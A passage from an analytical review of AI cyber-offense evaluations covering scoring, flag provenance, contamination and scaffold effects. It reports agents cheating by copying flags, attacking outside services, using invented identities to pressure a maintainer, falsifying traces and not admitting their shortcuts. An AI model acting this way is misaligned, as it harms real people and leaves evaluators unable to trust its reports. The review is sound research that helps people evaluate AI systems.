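Another problem with adding up milestones is that it treats them all as equally important. In one simple AutoPenBench task, two of the eight milestones are finding the machine and identifying its open service, so an agent can score 25% before it has attacked anything. In the results by category, the agent solved half of the network tasks and none of the cryptography tasks, but it reached only 8% of the milestones in the network tasks it failed, against 55% in cryptography. If a solved task counts as 100%, the averages are 54% for network tasks and 55% for cryptography,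 which hides the difference in how many tasks the agent solved.

Lee and Brumley avoid this by reporting each level separately. Good weights for a single total would be hard to find anyway. They write that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one tool call, but their own averages don't fit this. Mythos Preview took an average of 63 turns to reach the faulty code, 139 to gain some control inside the sandbox and 206 to get beyond it.

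Guiding questions have a different drawback because they change the performance they are supposed to measure. An agent asked which file contains the login details learns that the file exists and matters. With Cybench's questions, the share of tasks solved rose from 7.5% to 15% for Llama 3.1 405B and fell from 17.5% to 15% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's drop is one task out of 40, in a single attempt, so it may be chance. Some of Llama's improvement may come from extra steps, since an unguided agent had 15 steps in total, while one with five questions had up to 25.

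Even reminders with no technical content can have a large effect. In a second set of runs, Lee and Brumley reminded agents to submit what they had, to keep going if they stopped early, and to consolidate their work near the end. The number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 16 to 8, but connections to the model also failed about three times as often, which cut many of its runs short.

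Scoring the trace afterwards avoids most of this, because the agent never sees the milestones. DeepRed prompts its agents to reflect and plan every five steps, and the summary model uses these notes, so the scoring isn't completely separate from the attack. But the prompts don't reveal the next checkpoint.

### Finding out where an attack broke down

Partial scores are most useful when they change the explanation of a failure. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that tests whether an agent can remember something it found earlier. The agent has to discover a randomly generated value, take 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then use the value to get the final result. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 5 of 15, which looks like a weakness in Flash's memory.

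The checkpoints point to a different cause. Flash saw the value in only 6 of its 15 runs, so it had nothing to remember in the other nine. It succeeded in 5 of the 6 runs where it saw the value. The traces suggested that it kept trying to log in to a remote-access service when it should have been looking at the web services.

Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by telling Flash which services were which in one group of runs. In a matched group, they sent a message of the same length with no useful information. Flash found the value in 83 of 87 runs with the hint and in 57 of 87 without it. Across all valid runs in which it found the value, it finished the task 98% of the time.

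They then repeated the same experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the hint had the opposite effect. The model found the value in 90 of 91 runs without the hint but in only 72 of 91 with it. This is further evidence against comparing models by their guided scores, since the same help can raise one model's score and lower another's.

The runs without the hint also include a real case in which two agents' ranking reverses depending on whether partial progress or completion is scored. Gemini 3.7 Flash found the value far more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (99% of the time against 66%) but finished the task less often (44% against 64%), so it must have had trouble at a later stage. Shao and colleagues don't identify the cause, but it could be the scaffold, which they kept the same for both models. It limited replies to 1,024 tokens and ended a run after 12 consecutive formatting errors,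 and these limits may have suited the older model better.

Checkpoints can also reveal that a task doesn't test what its designers intended. Another of the tasks was meant to show how agents behave when they retry an action after an unclear result and get either a clear result or another unclear one. The two Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, but they generally switched to another approach after the first unclear result. No run reached a second unclear result, so the 90% success rate doesn't show how the models handle one.

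## Does a captured flag show that the agent carried out the attack?

A verifier that compares two strings can show that an agent submitted the right flag, but not how the agent got it (the flag's provenance).

In the invented network with a web server, a file server and a database server, the organisers expect an agent to get the flag by attacking its way to the database server. The verifier also records a 1 if the agent gets the flag in any of four other ways. The organisers may have left a copy in a settings file on the web server, where any agent that looks around will read it (exposure). If the network once featured in a public competition, the model may have seen the flag during training and repeat it (recall), or the agent may find a published solution online and copy the flag from there (lookup). Many flags are readable phrases in a fixed format, so an agent that has uncovered half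 of one can sometimes fill in the rest (guessing).

These shortcuts need different fixes. Organisers can move an exposed flag and use long random strings to make guessing impractical. Generating a new flag for every run rules out recalled and copied flags, but a model can still remember or look up the solution and then carry it out.

### How CTF-Abacus works out where a flag came from

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) present CTF-Abacus, which uses an agent's traces to reconstruct how it obtained the flag. They ran six models on 240 challenges from four public collections (Hack The Box, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and Cybench), which gave 1,435 attempts. All six models used the same scaffold, D-CIPHER, in which a planner assigns subtasks to other agents. Each attempt was limited to $3.

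CTF-Abacus first merges the actions of the planner and its helpers into one chronological sequence. Each step is a tool call and its output. CTF-Abacus also keeps the model's reasoning, though not as a step, because a flag may appear there first.

An AI judge then labels every step with a phase of a penetration test, such as intelligence gathering, vulnerability analysis or exploitation. It also labels each step with a technique from public catalogues that suit the type of challenge. If no technique fits, the judge can propose a new one, which people check before adding it to the list.

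Next, CTF-Abacus locates three events in the trace: the first real exploit, the first appearance of the flag, and the first submission. It reads the appearance and the submission directly from the trace, but it has to judge which step first exploits the target, because it has no reference solution to compare the trace with. It ignores flags that come from a test file or from the scaffold.

The order and source of these events determine the flag's provenance. If an agent exploits the file server at step 12 and the database server returns the flag at step 15, this is a genuine solve. If the flag had already turned up at step 4, in that forgotten settings file, CTF-Abacus would call it an "undemonstrated exploit", its term for exposure. A flag from an outside website counts as looked up. If a flag appears only in the model's reasoning, people decide whether the model recalled it, guessed it,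 picked it up from its instructions or other run context, or properly derived it, for example by decoding a short encrypted message without running any commands.

Two judges from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately labelled every trace to reveal any preference a judge had for its own family of models. The main figures use Opus 4.8's labels. Opus 4.8 was also one of the six attackers, so it labelled its own attempts.

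Security researchers re-judged 92 cases without seeing CTF-Abacus's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its verdicts of a genuine solve and 86.7% of its verdicts of an exposed flag. These percentages match 72 out of 77 and 13 out of 15, so the figure for exposed flags seems to depend on just 15 cases, which means the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 96%. The evidence that CTF-Abacus recognises genuine solves is therefore much firmer than the evidence that it recognises exposed flags.

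### What the traces showed

The table shows where the 1,056 flags the agents recovered came from. The counts for executed attacks and lookups are calculated from the published percentages and totals.

| Source of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target, after an executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derived in the model's reasoning, confirmed by people | 115 | 10.9% |
| Target, with no demonstrated attack (exposure) | 151 | 14.3% |
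| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Guessed, picked up from the run's context, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last four rows make up the 16.2% that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. Exposure is by far the largest part, with 151 cases, compared with 17 for recall and lookup together. Some of these exposures may be harmless, because reading a file may be all the organisers expected on a very easy challenge. Milner and colleagues concede that even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut on such challenges.

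Milner and colleagues also re-scored the models, counting only flags that followed an executed attack. Every model's score fell, by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. They report these falls as percentages, but they must be percentage points, because 27% of all recovered flags fail the stricter test. About two fifths of the drop comes from derived flags, which the stricter rule also rejects. That seems too strict for cryptography, where working out the answer is the task. If derived flags counted as solved, the average fall would be about 12 points instead of 20.

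The ranking changed as well. The correlation between the rankings under ordinary and strict scoring was 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With six models, this number is sensitive to small changes. For example, if one model drops from first place to fourth, Spearman's correlation, a common measure for comparing rankings, falls from 1 to 0.66. The correlation was 0.88 on Cybench but −0.06 on Hack The Box, where the two rankings had almost no relationship.

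No model was especially prone to shortcuts. The benchmark mattered much more, with an average fall of 11.4 points on CTFTiny and 29.8 on InterCode-CTF. Cybench had the largest share of unsupported flags, 31%, although the agents recovered the fewest flags there, so a hard benchmark can still have a lot of doubtful successes.

Removing faulty challenges would not fully solve the problem, because the same challenge can test one agent's attacking skill and give another agent a way around the attack. Only five challenges exposed their flag to all six models, which would account for about 30 of the 151 exposures. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40% had a mixture of executed attacks and other routes, or 33% if derived flags are credited.

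There is also no quick way to pick out the doubtful flags. Milner and colleagues tried a detector that looked for suspicious keywords in the command that first produced the flag. It raised an alarm for 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of those that followed an executed attack, so it was practically useless. For instance, printing the readable text in a program file can be part of a proper analysis or can simply reveal a flag that someone left there. Genuine solves tended to reach later phases of an attack, but no single feature of a run reliably identified them.

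In two of the traces, the usual scoring gave the agent full marks on a broken challenge. In an InterCode-CTF challenge, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine. It described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. In a Cybench challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it found a solution containing the flag in the organisers' public code repository. A zero would also have been misleading, because neither agent had a chance to attempt the attack. The fairest treatment would be to repair the challenges and run them again.

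### Reused challenges, live challenges and web search

Recall is only the most visible effect of contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. A model that remembers how to solve a challenge can also carry out every step and read the flag from the target. CTF-Abacus would count this as a genuine solve, and the agent did carry out the attack, but it might have failed on a new challenge of the same difficulty. The count of nine recalled flags is therefore a poor measure of how much contamination raised the scores.

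One way to estimate the full effect is to test agents on challenges that have no published solutions yet. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in five live competitions in 2025. To avoid distorting the competition, their software made all the agents appear as one team and passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge. Each agent still saw only its own progress, so one agent's success didn't close the challenge to the others.

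GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each ran in two scaffolds, with up to three attempts per challenge. The six model-scaffold combinations solved an average of 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of 180 older challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which come from competitions held between 2017 and 2023.

This gap is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, because the live challenges may have been harder. Difficulty ratings on CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, were broadly similar for both sets, but they apply to whole events, not single challenges. Lee and colleagues describe the evidence as suggestive. The live scores also rest on few successes. The published percentages are consistent with 176 challenges, of which the weakest combinations would have solved nine and the best 17. All three models have long been superseded, and published solutions have had more time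 to enter the training data of newer models.

The three models ranked in the same order on old and live challenges. Contamination may therefore have inflated their scores without changing the order, but three models are too few to establish this.

Lee and colleagues also tried to suppress recall on the old challenges by telling two models to rely only on their own reasoning and not use any knowledge from training about the assignment. The number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Some of this drop may be chance, and some may have occurred because the instruction ruled out "any pre-trained knowledge", which the models could have taken to include ordinary security knowledge. A model also can't necessarily ignore what it remembers when told to.

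Looking up a solution during the test is easier to observe. When Lee and colleagues added web search to the D-CIPHER scaffold, its success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. In the logs, they found 71 cases of what they call cheating. In 63, the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in eight it used a published solution. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the flags.

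If all three models tried all 180 challenges, the improvement corresponds to 62 extra solves, fewer than the 71 cases of cheating. Copying could therefore explain the entire gain, although some of the attempts that involved cheating may have failed, and the agent might have solved some of the challenges anyway. Even so, the higher score is not good evidence that web search made the agent a better attacker.

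Some web searches are legitimate, though. Human players routinely look up a type of weakness or a tool, and Lee and colleagues found that the agent did too. In one challenge, it read general explanations of common techniques, then analysed the program and exploited it. Disqualifying every run that used web search would exclude this success along with the copied flags.

### When agents act outside the test

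An agent that copies a published solution goes outside the task but doesn't harm anyone, while other shortcuts involve systems that the agent has no permission to touch. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, covers both kinds. AISI defined cheating as any shortcut to the goal that was outside the task's scope or against its rules. Agents searched for solutions online, probed the evaluation software for answers, and attacked machines that weren't part of the target.

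All five models in the analysis attempted this in some runs. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The rates are minimum estimates because the AI monitor that searched the traces may have missed cases. They also include many failed attempts, so they can't be compared directly with CTF-Abacus's 16.2%.

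When asked afterwards, the agents didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often contained nothing about the shortcut either. AISI therefore has people read the traces before it publishes a capability result. It reports that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated its published scores.

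Two incidents in the summer of 2026 involved real organisations. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the exploit-development benchmark, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the agents compromised four services in total.

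Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the vulnerability they were told to use couldn't give them control of the program. ExploitGym's developers hadn't intended this. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had a way to produce correct flags without attacking the target. Their reasoning shows that they kept going because they expected the scorer to read their traces and reject even a correct flag if it didn't come from the intended vulnerability. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

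As METR understands it, OpenAI had no provenance check, and the flags alone would have been enough. Such a check would have caught the agents only if their traces were accurate. But the agents also looked for ways to falsify their traces, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the traces it evaluated. A false trace can make a shortcut look like an attack, which is a problem for CTF-Abacus and any similar method. Evaluators need records that the agent can't alter, ideally from both the target machines and the agent's side.

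METR's figures are estimates, because the investigators had over a thousand very long traces and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR's count of agents and general account of events are probably more reliable than its exact figure for the share of falsified traces.

AISI's incident happened later in July, in an evaluation that compared an old and a new cyber range. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43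 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. OpenAI says AISI considered the actions of OpenAI's model unsanctioned because they involved real outside accounts and services and weren't needed to complete the task.

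AISI had again made some of the tasks harder than intended. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the range without leaving the permitted scope. This can't be the only cause, since some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for models from other companies, and AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

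An agent that breaks into an outside service to get a flag hasn't shown that it can exploit the intended vulnerability, so it shouldn't get credit for the task. But it has shown that it can break into a real service, which may well be harder. If evaluators recorded only a zero, the agent would look the same as one that gave up after the first error. They should therefore mark the task as unsolved and report the break-in separately.

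### What a test without internet access measures

The obvious response is to disconnect the agents from the internet. AISI had connected them because real attackers have internet access too, and because the agents needed it to download tools. AISI has since paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. OpenAI went further in one respect by ending internet access for its most advanced models during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

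Disconnecting the agent from the internet makes the test safer and, because websites change, easier to repeat. It also changes which skills count. If a one-day vulnerability has a published exploit, a connected agent can find and adapt it, as a real attacker would. A disconnected agent has to write its own exploit or remember the published one. This favours models with more recent training data, which are more likely to have seen the exploit, and removes the advantage of agents that are good at searching. The organisers' choice of installed tools also matters more, because the agent can't download what is missing.

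An offline score can therefore underestimate what the same agent would do in a real attack. It can still overstate the agent's attacking skill, because disconnecting the agent prevents lookup but not exposure, recall or guessing. Disconnection would have removed only eight of the 171 unsupported flags in Milner and colleagues' study, but it would have prevented all 71 cases of copying by the agent with web search that Lee and colleagues tested.

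Evaluators also need to confirm that an offline test is offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access. Anthropic found three cases by scanning about 141,000 traces. It missed the fourth at first because the scan had left out some of the runs with internet access. Other scores from evaluations labelled offline may include outside help that nobody has noticed.

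Partial internet access is a reasonable compromise. Organisers could provide a fixed copy of manuals, security tools and public vulnerability reports, but leave out solutions to the challenges. Every agent would then have the same material, and none could reach a real organisation. AISI is similarly building detailed network controls into its ranges to keep the tests realistic without leaving the connection open.

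Live competitions offer another solution to the lookup problem, because the answers aren't online yet. Lee and colleagues prefer them for this reason, and argue that disabling search would hide part of an agent's ability. But a competition ends after a few days, so researchers can't repeat it under the same conditions. The agent also still needs strict limits on what it can reach outside the competition.

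Changes in internet access also complicate comparisons over time. If one model took a test with open internet access in June 2026 and its successor took it without internet access in November, evaluators would have to rerun the older model without access to see how much of the difference in scores came from the change of model.

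## How much of a score belongs to the model and how much to its scaffold?

As with AgentCyberRange, a higher score may be due to the scaffold rather than the model. Leaderboards can hide this. Vats and Golev (2026) point out in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that public rankings of coding agents typically name the model but often don't specify the scaffold.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) provide an extreme case in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They had ten human professionals and several agents attack a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and scored each participant on the severity and technical difficulty of the vulnerabilities it found. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, a scaffold they built, 38.6 in Codex, and 19.4 in CyAgent, the scaffold published with Cybench. It outscored five of the ten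 professionals in ARTEMIS and scored below all ten in CyAgent, and a leaderboard with a single row for GPT-5 could have shown either result.

Much of the difference probably comes from when each agent stopped. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours. ARTEMIS kept going for all ten hours that counted, because it regularly summarises its progress, clears the model's memory and starts a new session. GPT-5 also ran in MAPTA, a scaffold made for penetration testing, where it refused the task and found nothing. It didn't refuse in ARTEMIS, so its zero in MAPTA isn't evidence that it lacks skill.

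On Cybench, the same scaffold, ARTEMIS, made almost no difference. GPT-5 solved 18 of the 37 tasks (48.6%) with ARTEMIS and 17 (45.9%) with CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They designed ARTEMIS to plan and keep track of long attacks, which short CTF tasks hardly require. The size of the scaffold's effect therefore depends on the task, so a result from one benchmark can't be carried over to another.

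### Changing one part at a time

Researchers can separate the model's effect from the scaffold's by running one model in many scaffolds or many models in one scaffold. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) did both in *Baselines Before Architecture*, using the XBOW benchmark, a set of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications.

GPT-5 first ran in three general-purpose coding agents, with at most $0.75 per task and two passes through the benchmark. It solved an average of 67% of the tasks in Codex, 53% in OpenCode and 50% in Pi. Codex also cost about 2.3 times as much per pass as the other two, which quit earlier on many of the tasks they failed.

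With Codex as the scaffold for every model, GPT-5 solved 67% of tasks, GPT-5.2 80% and GPT-5.5 92%. The newer models had higher spending limits, up to $5 per task for GPT-5.5, but this can't explain the whole improvement. GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for no more than $0.75 each, while GPT-5 solved only 81 across both of its passes combined.

MAPTA's developers report 76.9% on XBOW with GPT-5, and PentestGPT V2's developers report 91% with Claude Opus 4.5. The 14-point gap could come from the scaffold, the model or both. Dhakal and colleagues compared each specialised scaffold with plain Codex on the closest available model. MAPTA was 9.6 points ahead with GPT-5, and PentestGPT V2 was 5.2 points ahead with GPT-5.2. A coding agent with no special security features therefore achieves most of what either system does. The comparison is approximate, because Dhakal and colleagues used the published scores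 for both systems and had to repair about 40 of the targets for their own runs.

Security instructions alone didn't help Codex solve more tasks. With GPT-5, it solved 58 to 68 tasks per pass using two sets of security instructions, each tested in two passes, compared with 70 in both passes using the standard instructions.

A specialised scaffold can lower a model's score. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* compares 13 open-source attack scaffolds and two plain coding agents on 22 XBOW challenges, all with the same DeepSeek model. The plain agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, scored 72 and 69 points (the scoring rule implies a maximum of 130), more than most of the specialised scaffolds. Three of the six scaffolds with a built-in library of attack knowledge improved clearly when the researchers removed it. One of the three, Cruiser, went from 42 points to 57. Judging by the logs, the library often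 returned material that didn't fit the target and sent the agent in the wrong direction.

Testing every model in every scaffold is more informative but also more expensive. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with five scaffolds and four models. The scaffolds' best-of-three scores on XBOW ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5.

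Deng and colleagues conclude that scaffolds matter less as models improve, and write that the gap between the best and worst scores shrank by over half. They measured that gap as a ratio. In percentage points, it shrank by only a quarter, from 12 to 9. They also had a reason to find fault with the older scaffolds, since the same paper introduces a new one, PentestGPT V2.

Their results also show that a ranking of scaffolds can depend on the model. VulnBot was five points ahead of PentestAgent with GPT-4o and four points behind it with GPT-5. Another scaffold, Cochise, compromised 4 of 13 practice machines with each of the four models, while the other scaffolds compromised 4–6 with GPT-4o and 7–8 with GPT-5. Testing the models only in Cochise would have made them look equally good.

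### One model in five scaffolds

In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model, alias2-mini, in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. Each scaffold had one attempt per challenge and the same time limit. Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which makes the model and two of the scaffolds, CAI and GCAI.

| Scaffold | Solved, of 33 | Total cost | Cost per solved challenge |
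|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 | $341 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 | $114 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 | $97 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 | $128 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 | $104 |
| All except Mistral Vibe, run separately and combined | 17 | $8,841 | $520 |
| The same four, sharing findings | 19 | $5,480 | $288 |

The model was the same throughout, so only the scaffold and chance can explain the range from 7 to 15. CAI's low score looks like another case of stopping early. CAI issued 386 commands in total, about 12 per challenge, while Claude Code issued 8,370.

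Claude Code and Codex tied for the most challenges solved, but Claude Code used about three times as many tokens. In ordinary programming tasks, Vats and Golev found that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times between scaffolds, although success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points. The factor of 40 may be too high, because it relies on a count for the scaffold Goose that works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn. That seems too few for an agent that normally has to send the model its instructions and the conversation so far on every turn. The other two scaffolds in that study differed by less than a factor of two.

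There is no sign that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues favoured the company's own scaffolds, which did worse than those from OpenAI and Anthropic. But GCAI had one advantage, because an automated process had repeatedly rewritten it and kept only the versions that scored better on Cybench challenges, so it might do worse on unfamiliar ones.

The researchers' main conclusion is that combining different scaffolds works best. Four scaffolds together solved 17 challenges, two more than the best one alone, and Claude Code, Codex and CAI each solved one challenge that none of the other three did. But using four scaffolds also meant four attempts, and a second attempt with the same scaffold might have added just as much. In the XBOW tests by Dhakal and colleagues, a second pass with GPT-5 in Codex raised the number of solved tasks from 70 to 81, a 16% increase, compared with the 13% increase from 15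 to 17 here. Alias Robotics had also tested alias2-mini on these 33 challenges with three attempts each, under different limits, and it solved 16.

The result of 19 has a similar problem. The four agents worked at the same time and could write their findings to a shared file. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues name five challenges that were solved this way but not when the agents ran side by side without communicating. CAI solved three of the five, but according to the activity log, it never read the file or wrote to it. Shared findings can't have helped it, so these three solves are probably due to chance. With only one run of each setup, a difference of two challenges is weak evidence that sharing works.

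The paper's figures are also not fully consistent. An appendix lists 20 solved challenges for Codex, 19 for CAI, 18 for Claude Code and 17 for GCAI. The main results came after a fix to the anti-cheating measures, so the appendix's higher numbers may be left over from an earlier round. If so, the fix affected CAI much more than the others, and the scaffold comparison would have looked very different without it.

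### Five ways of organising the same agents

A scaffold can also divide the work between several copies of a model. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026), David and Gervais of University College London tested whether this helps. They ran every combination of five ways of organising agents, three models and 20 small targets with one vulnerability each, once with access to the target's source code and once without, for a total of 600 runs. An attack counted as validated if the agent named the right type of vulnerability and a program confirmed that the exploit worked.

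The last column of the table is the cost per validated finding multiplied by the share of runs that produced one. This column isn't in the paper.

| Organisation | How it works | Validated | Cost per validated finding | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Lists possible vulnerabilities and tests them in turn | 50.8% | $0.058 | $0.029 |
| Independent | Three such agents work separately, and the best result counts | 64.2% | $0.143 | $0.092 |
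| Voting | Three agents vote on what to test, with one fallback | 45.8% | $0.212 | $0.097 |
| Central | A planner picks one vulnerability for a specialist to test | 36.7% | $0.115 | $0.042 |
| Hybrid | Two branches each test one vulnerability | 51.7% | $0.155 | $0.080 |

Changing the organisation moved the result by 27.5 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by only 4.5, from 47.5% for Claude Opus 4 to 52.0% for Kimi K2, with GPT-5.2 in between.

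The independent agents came first, but a run with them cost about 3.1 times as much as a run with the single agent. They don't communicate, so using them is practically the same as running the single agent three times and keeping the best result. Most of the 13-point lead is therefore probably due to extra attempts. The right comparison would be with the single agent's success rate when given three tries, but David and Gervais ran each combination only once, so their data can't provide that rate.

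Extra attempts only help on targets that an agent can sometimes exploit. If three agents each had an independent 50.8% chance on every target, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The actual figure was 64.2%, partly because no agent exploited four of the 20 targets in any run.

Higher spending alone doesn't explain the ranking either. The voting agents cost slightly more per run than the independent ones and did worse than the single agent. The five designs probably rank differently partly because they allow different numbers of tries. The single agent can work through its whole list of suspected vulnerabilities, while the voting agents test at most two and the central planner only one. If the planner's first guess is wrong, the run fails, even if the correct answer was second on its list. The central design may therefore have come last more because of this limit than because it uses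 a planner.

The small difference between the models should also be interpreted cautiously. Most targets have fewer than 40 lines of code, which may be too few to reveal differences in ability. The three models could also be similarly good at this kind of task. A much weaker or stronger fourth model would have widened the range without any change to the scaffolds.

The same is true of every study that tries to divide a score between model and scaffold. The table compares the percentage-point gap between the best and worst results in each experiment.

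| Experiment | Gap between scaffolds | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|
| David and Gervais, 20 small targets | 27.5 | 4.5 |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Cybench | 24 | one model only |
| Dhakal and colleagues, XBOW | 17 | 25 |
| Deng and colleagues, XBOW | 9–12 | 7–15 |
| Lin and colleagues, Cybench | 3 | 33 |

The 33-point gap in the last row is between o3-mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, two models of very different ability, and the 3-point gap is between two scaffolds that both work well on short tasks. With two similar models and one badly designed scaffold, the same benchmark would have shown a larger gap between scaffolds than between models. A study can only show how much each part mattered among the models and scaffolds it included, so no general percentage of a score belongs to the model.

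### A common scaffold or the best one for each model?

A fair comparison of models could use the same scaffold for all of them or the best scaffold for each. The two approaches can produce opposite rankings. The clearest example comes from outside security, on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the original code. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 39 CORE-Bench tasks, running each in CORE-Agent, a scaffold associated with the benchmark, in the open-source scaffold OpenCode and in its own developer's scaffold.

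| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 85% | 95% |

In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 is 49 points ahead of GPT-5.4. In the other two columns, GPT-5.4 is ahead by a single task, which is too little to rank them. The reasoning settings varied somewhat between the columns, but judging from the traces, a more important cause is that GPT-5.4 tried to read the answer off an image in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% in Codex. Across the scaffolds, agents that resorted to images after failing to run the original code got the answer right only about half the time.

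Running both models in the same scaffold therefore doesn't make the comparison neutral. CORE-Agent and OpenCode lead to different conclusions about the same two models, and Nadgir and colleagues write that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable". Averaging the three columns wouldn't solve this, because Opus 4.6 would lead by about 15 points entirely due to GPT-5.4's poor result in one of them.

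Testing models in a common scaffold can show the effect of replacing only the model in a particular agent. This is useful to a company that has its own penetration-testing software and wants to choose a model for it. It is also useful for tracking progress over time, as long as the scaffold doesn't hinder newer models, as Cochise did. To support the broader claim that one model is better at attacking than another, researchers would need to find the same ranking in several quite different scaffolds.

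Giving each model its best scaffold shows how far an attacker could get with it. This is more relevant to assessing risk, since a capable attacker won't keep using software that holds the model back. But nobody knows what the best scaffold is. Without ARTEMIS, GPT-5's best score on the university network would have been 38.6 instead of 53.2. Such a score is therefore only a lower limit on what the model can do, and it depends on how much work people have put into scaffolds for that model.

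The developer's own scaffold is a convenient substitute, and AgentCyberRange used it for four of its six models, but it isn't always the best choice. Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent than in Anthropic's Claude Code. A coding agent may also refuse security work that the same model would do in another scaffold. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 refused the work on the university network, but ARTEMIS agents running on the same model did not refuse.

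Researchers who look for the best scaffold should give every model the same number of candidate scaffolds and the same amount of tuning, and choose the scaffold using practice tasks that don't count towards the score. Otherwise the search inflates the result. Nadgir and colleagues calculated that Opus 4.5 would reach 100% if someone picked the most successful scaffold for each task after seeing the results, although it never scored more than 90% with any single scaffold.

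Most benchmark organisers could use both kinds of scaffold and publish each pairing of model and scaffold as its own row. Vats and Golev also recommend ranking pairs instead of models. If one model leads with both scaffolds by more than the usual variation between runs, it is reasonable to credit the model. If the order changes with the scaffold, only the pairings can be ranked. Dhakal and colleagues propose a similar test for new scaffolds, which should outperform a plain coding agent with the same model and a comparable budget. The budget has to cover all the attempts, or three agents working in parallel will look like a better design than one.

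## How do budgets and repeated runs affect the ranking?

The budget matters just as much in comparisons between single agents. Researchers can limit an attempt by steps, tokens, time or money, but two agents with the same limit on one of these usually use different amounts of the others.

AgentCyberRange allows 150 steps for a web application and 500 for a range, with a two-hour limit on each. The table shows the agents' average usage without hints. Liu and colleagues label the token column "Cost (M)", which most likely means millions of tokens.

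| Model and scaffold | Web, million tokens | Web, minutes | Ranges, million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 14.8 | 28 | 37.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 12.9 | 25 | 40.0 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max, Qwen Code | 7.2 | 38 | 21.8 |
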